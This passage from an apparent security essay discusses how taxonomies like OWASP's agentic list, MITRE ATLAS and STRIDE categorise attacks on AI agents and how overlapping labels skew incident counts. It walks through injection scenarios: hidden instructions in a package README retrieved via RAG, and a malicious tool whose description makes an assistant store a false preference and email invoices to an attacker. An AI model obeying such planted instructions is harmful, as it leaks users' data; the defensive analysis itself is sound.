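Nesbitt searched OWASP's agentic list for scenarios involving packages and found them in all ten categories. In one scenario, a package's README file contains hidden instructions, and an agent retrieves the file through RAG. A package team that scans only code would miss the instructions, and a document team that checks only who edited the handbook would not check the package.

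Nesbitt regrouped the scenarios under headings from package management, but the headings still overlap. He says an MCP server published under a misspelling of a popular name is an attack on names, registries and metadata, three of his headings. Better categories might reduce such overlaps, but a list that covers both how an attack arrives and what it does will always have some.

Overlapping categories also distort statistics. Suppose the invoice company records ten incidents in a year, labels four of them as both supply-chain attacks and memory poisoning, and gives the other six one label each. Adding up the categories gives 14 incidents instead of ten. Allowing only one label per incident would correct the total, but if the company always chose the supply-chain label for those four, its figures would understate how often attackers had poisoned the assistant's memory.

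Defenders of separate categories can argue that overlap does little harm if the categories are cross-referenced. Shen and colleagues map each of their 38 threats to OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, and to STRIDE, an older scheme that sorts threats into six types such as spoofing and tampering. They assign some threats to more than one STRIDE type, such as credential theft, which they classify as both spoofing and information disclosure.

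ATLAS has links of this kind between its own entries. MITRE's entry on poisoned agent tools names AI software and remote connections as ways for the tool to arrive, and prompt injection and tool calls as things it may do next. A company could use such links to record an attack as a series of steps. For the converter with the false preference, the record would have one incident number and four steps:

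1. The company installs a malicious tool from a registry (supply-chain compromise).
2. The tool's description gives the model instructions (prompt injection).
3. The model saves a false preference (context poisoning, memory variant).
4. The assistant emails invoices to the attacker (tool invocation).

The company counts incident numbers to find out how many incidents it had, and counts the records that contain the third step to find out how often its memory checks failed. It can do both without assigning the attack to a single category.

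References to entries in security lists can go out of date when the entries are renumbered. PointGuard AI's guide refers to the supply-chain entry as LLM03:2025. Supply chain was third in the 2025 list, as slides by Sotiropoulos show, but SC Media reports that excessive agency is third in the 2026 version. A reference to "LLM03" without the year could now point to the wrong risk.

A link between two entries also can't show whether both steps happened in a particular incident. The company would need the assistant's logs to establish that the converter's description led to the false preference. If the investigator finds the malicious package, labels the incident "supply chain" and closes it once the package is removed, nobody may ever check the assistant's memory.
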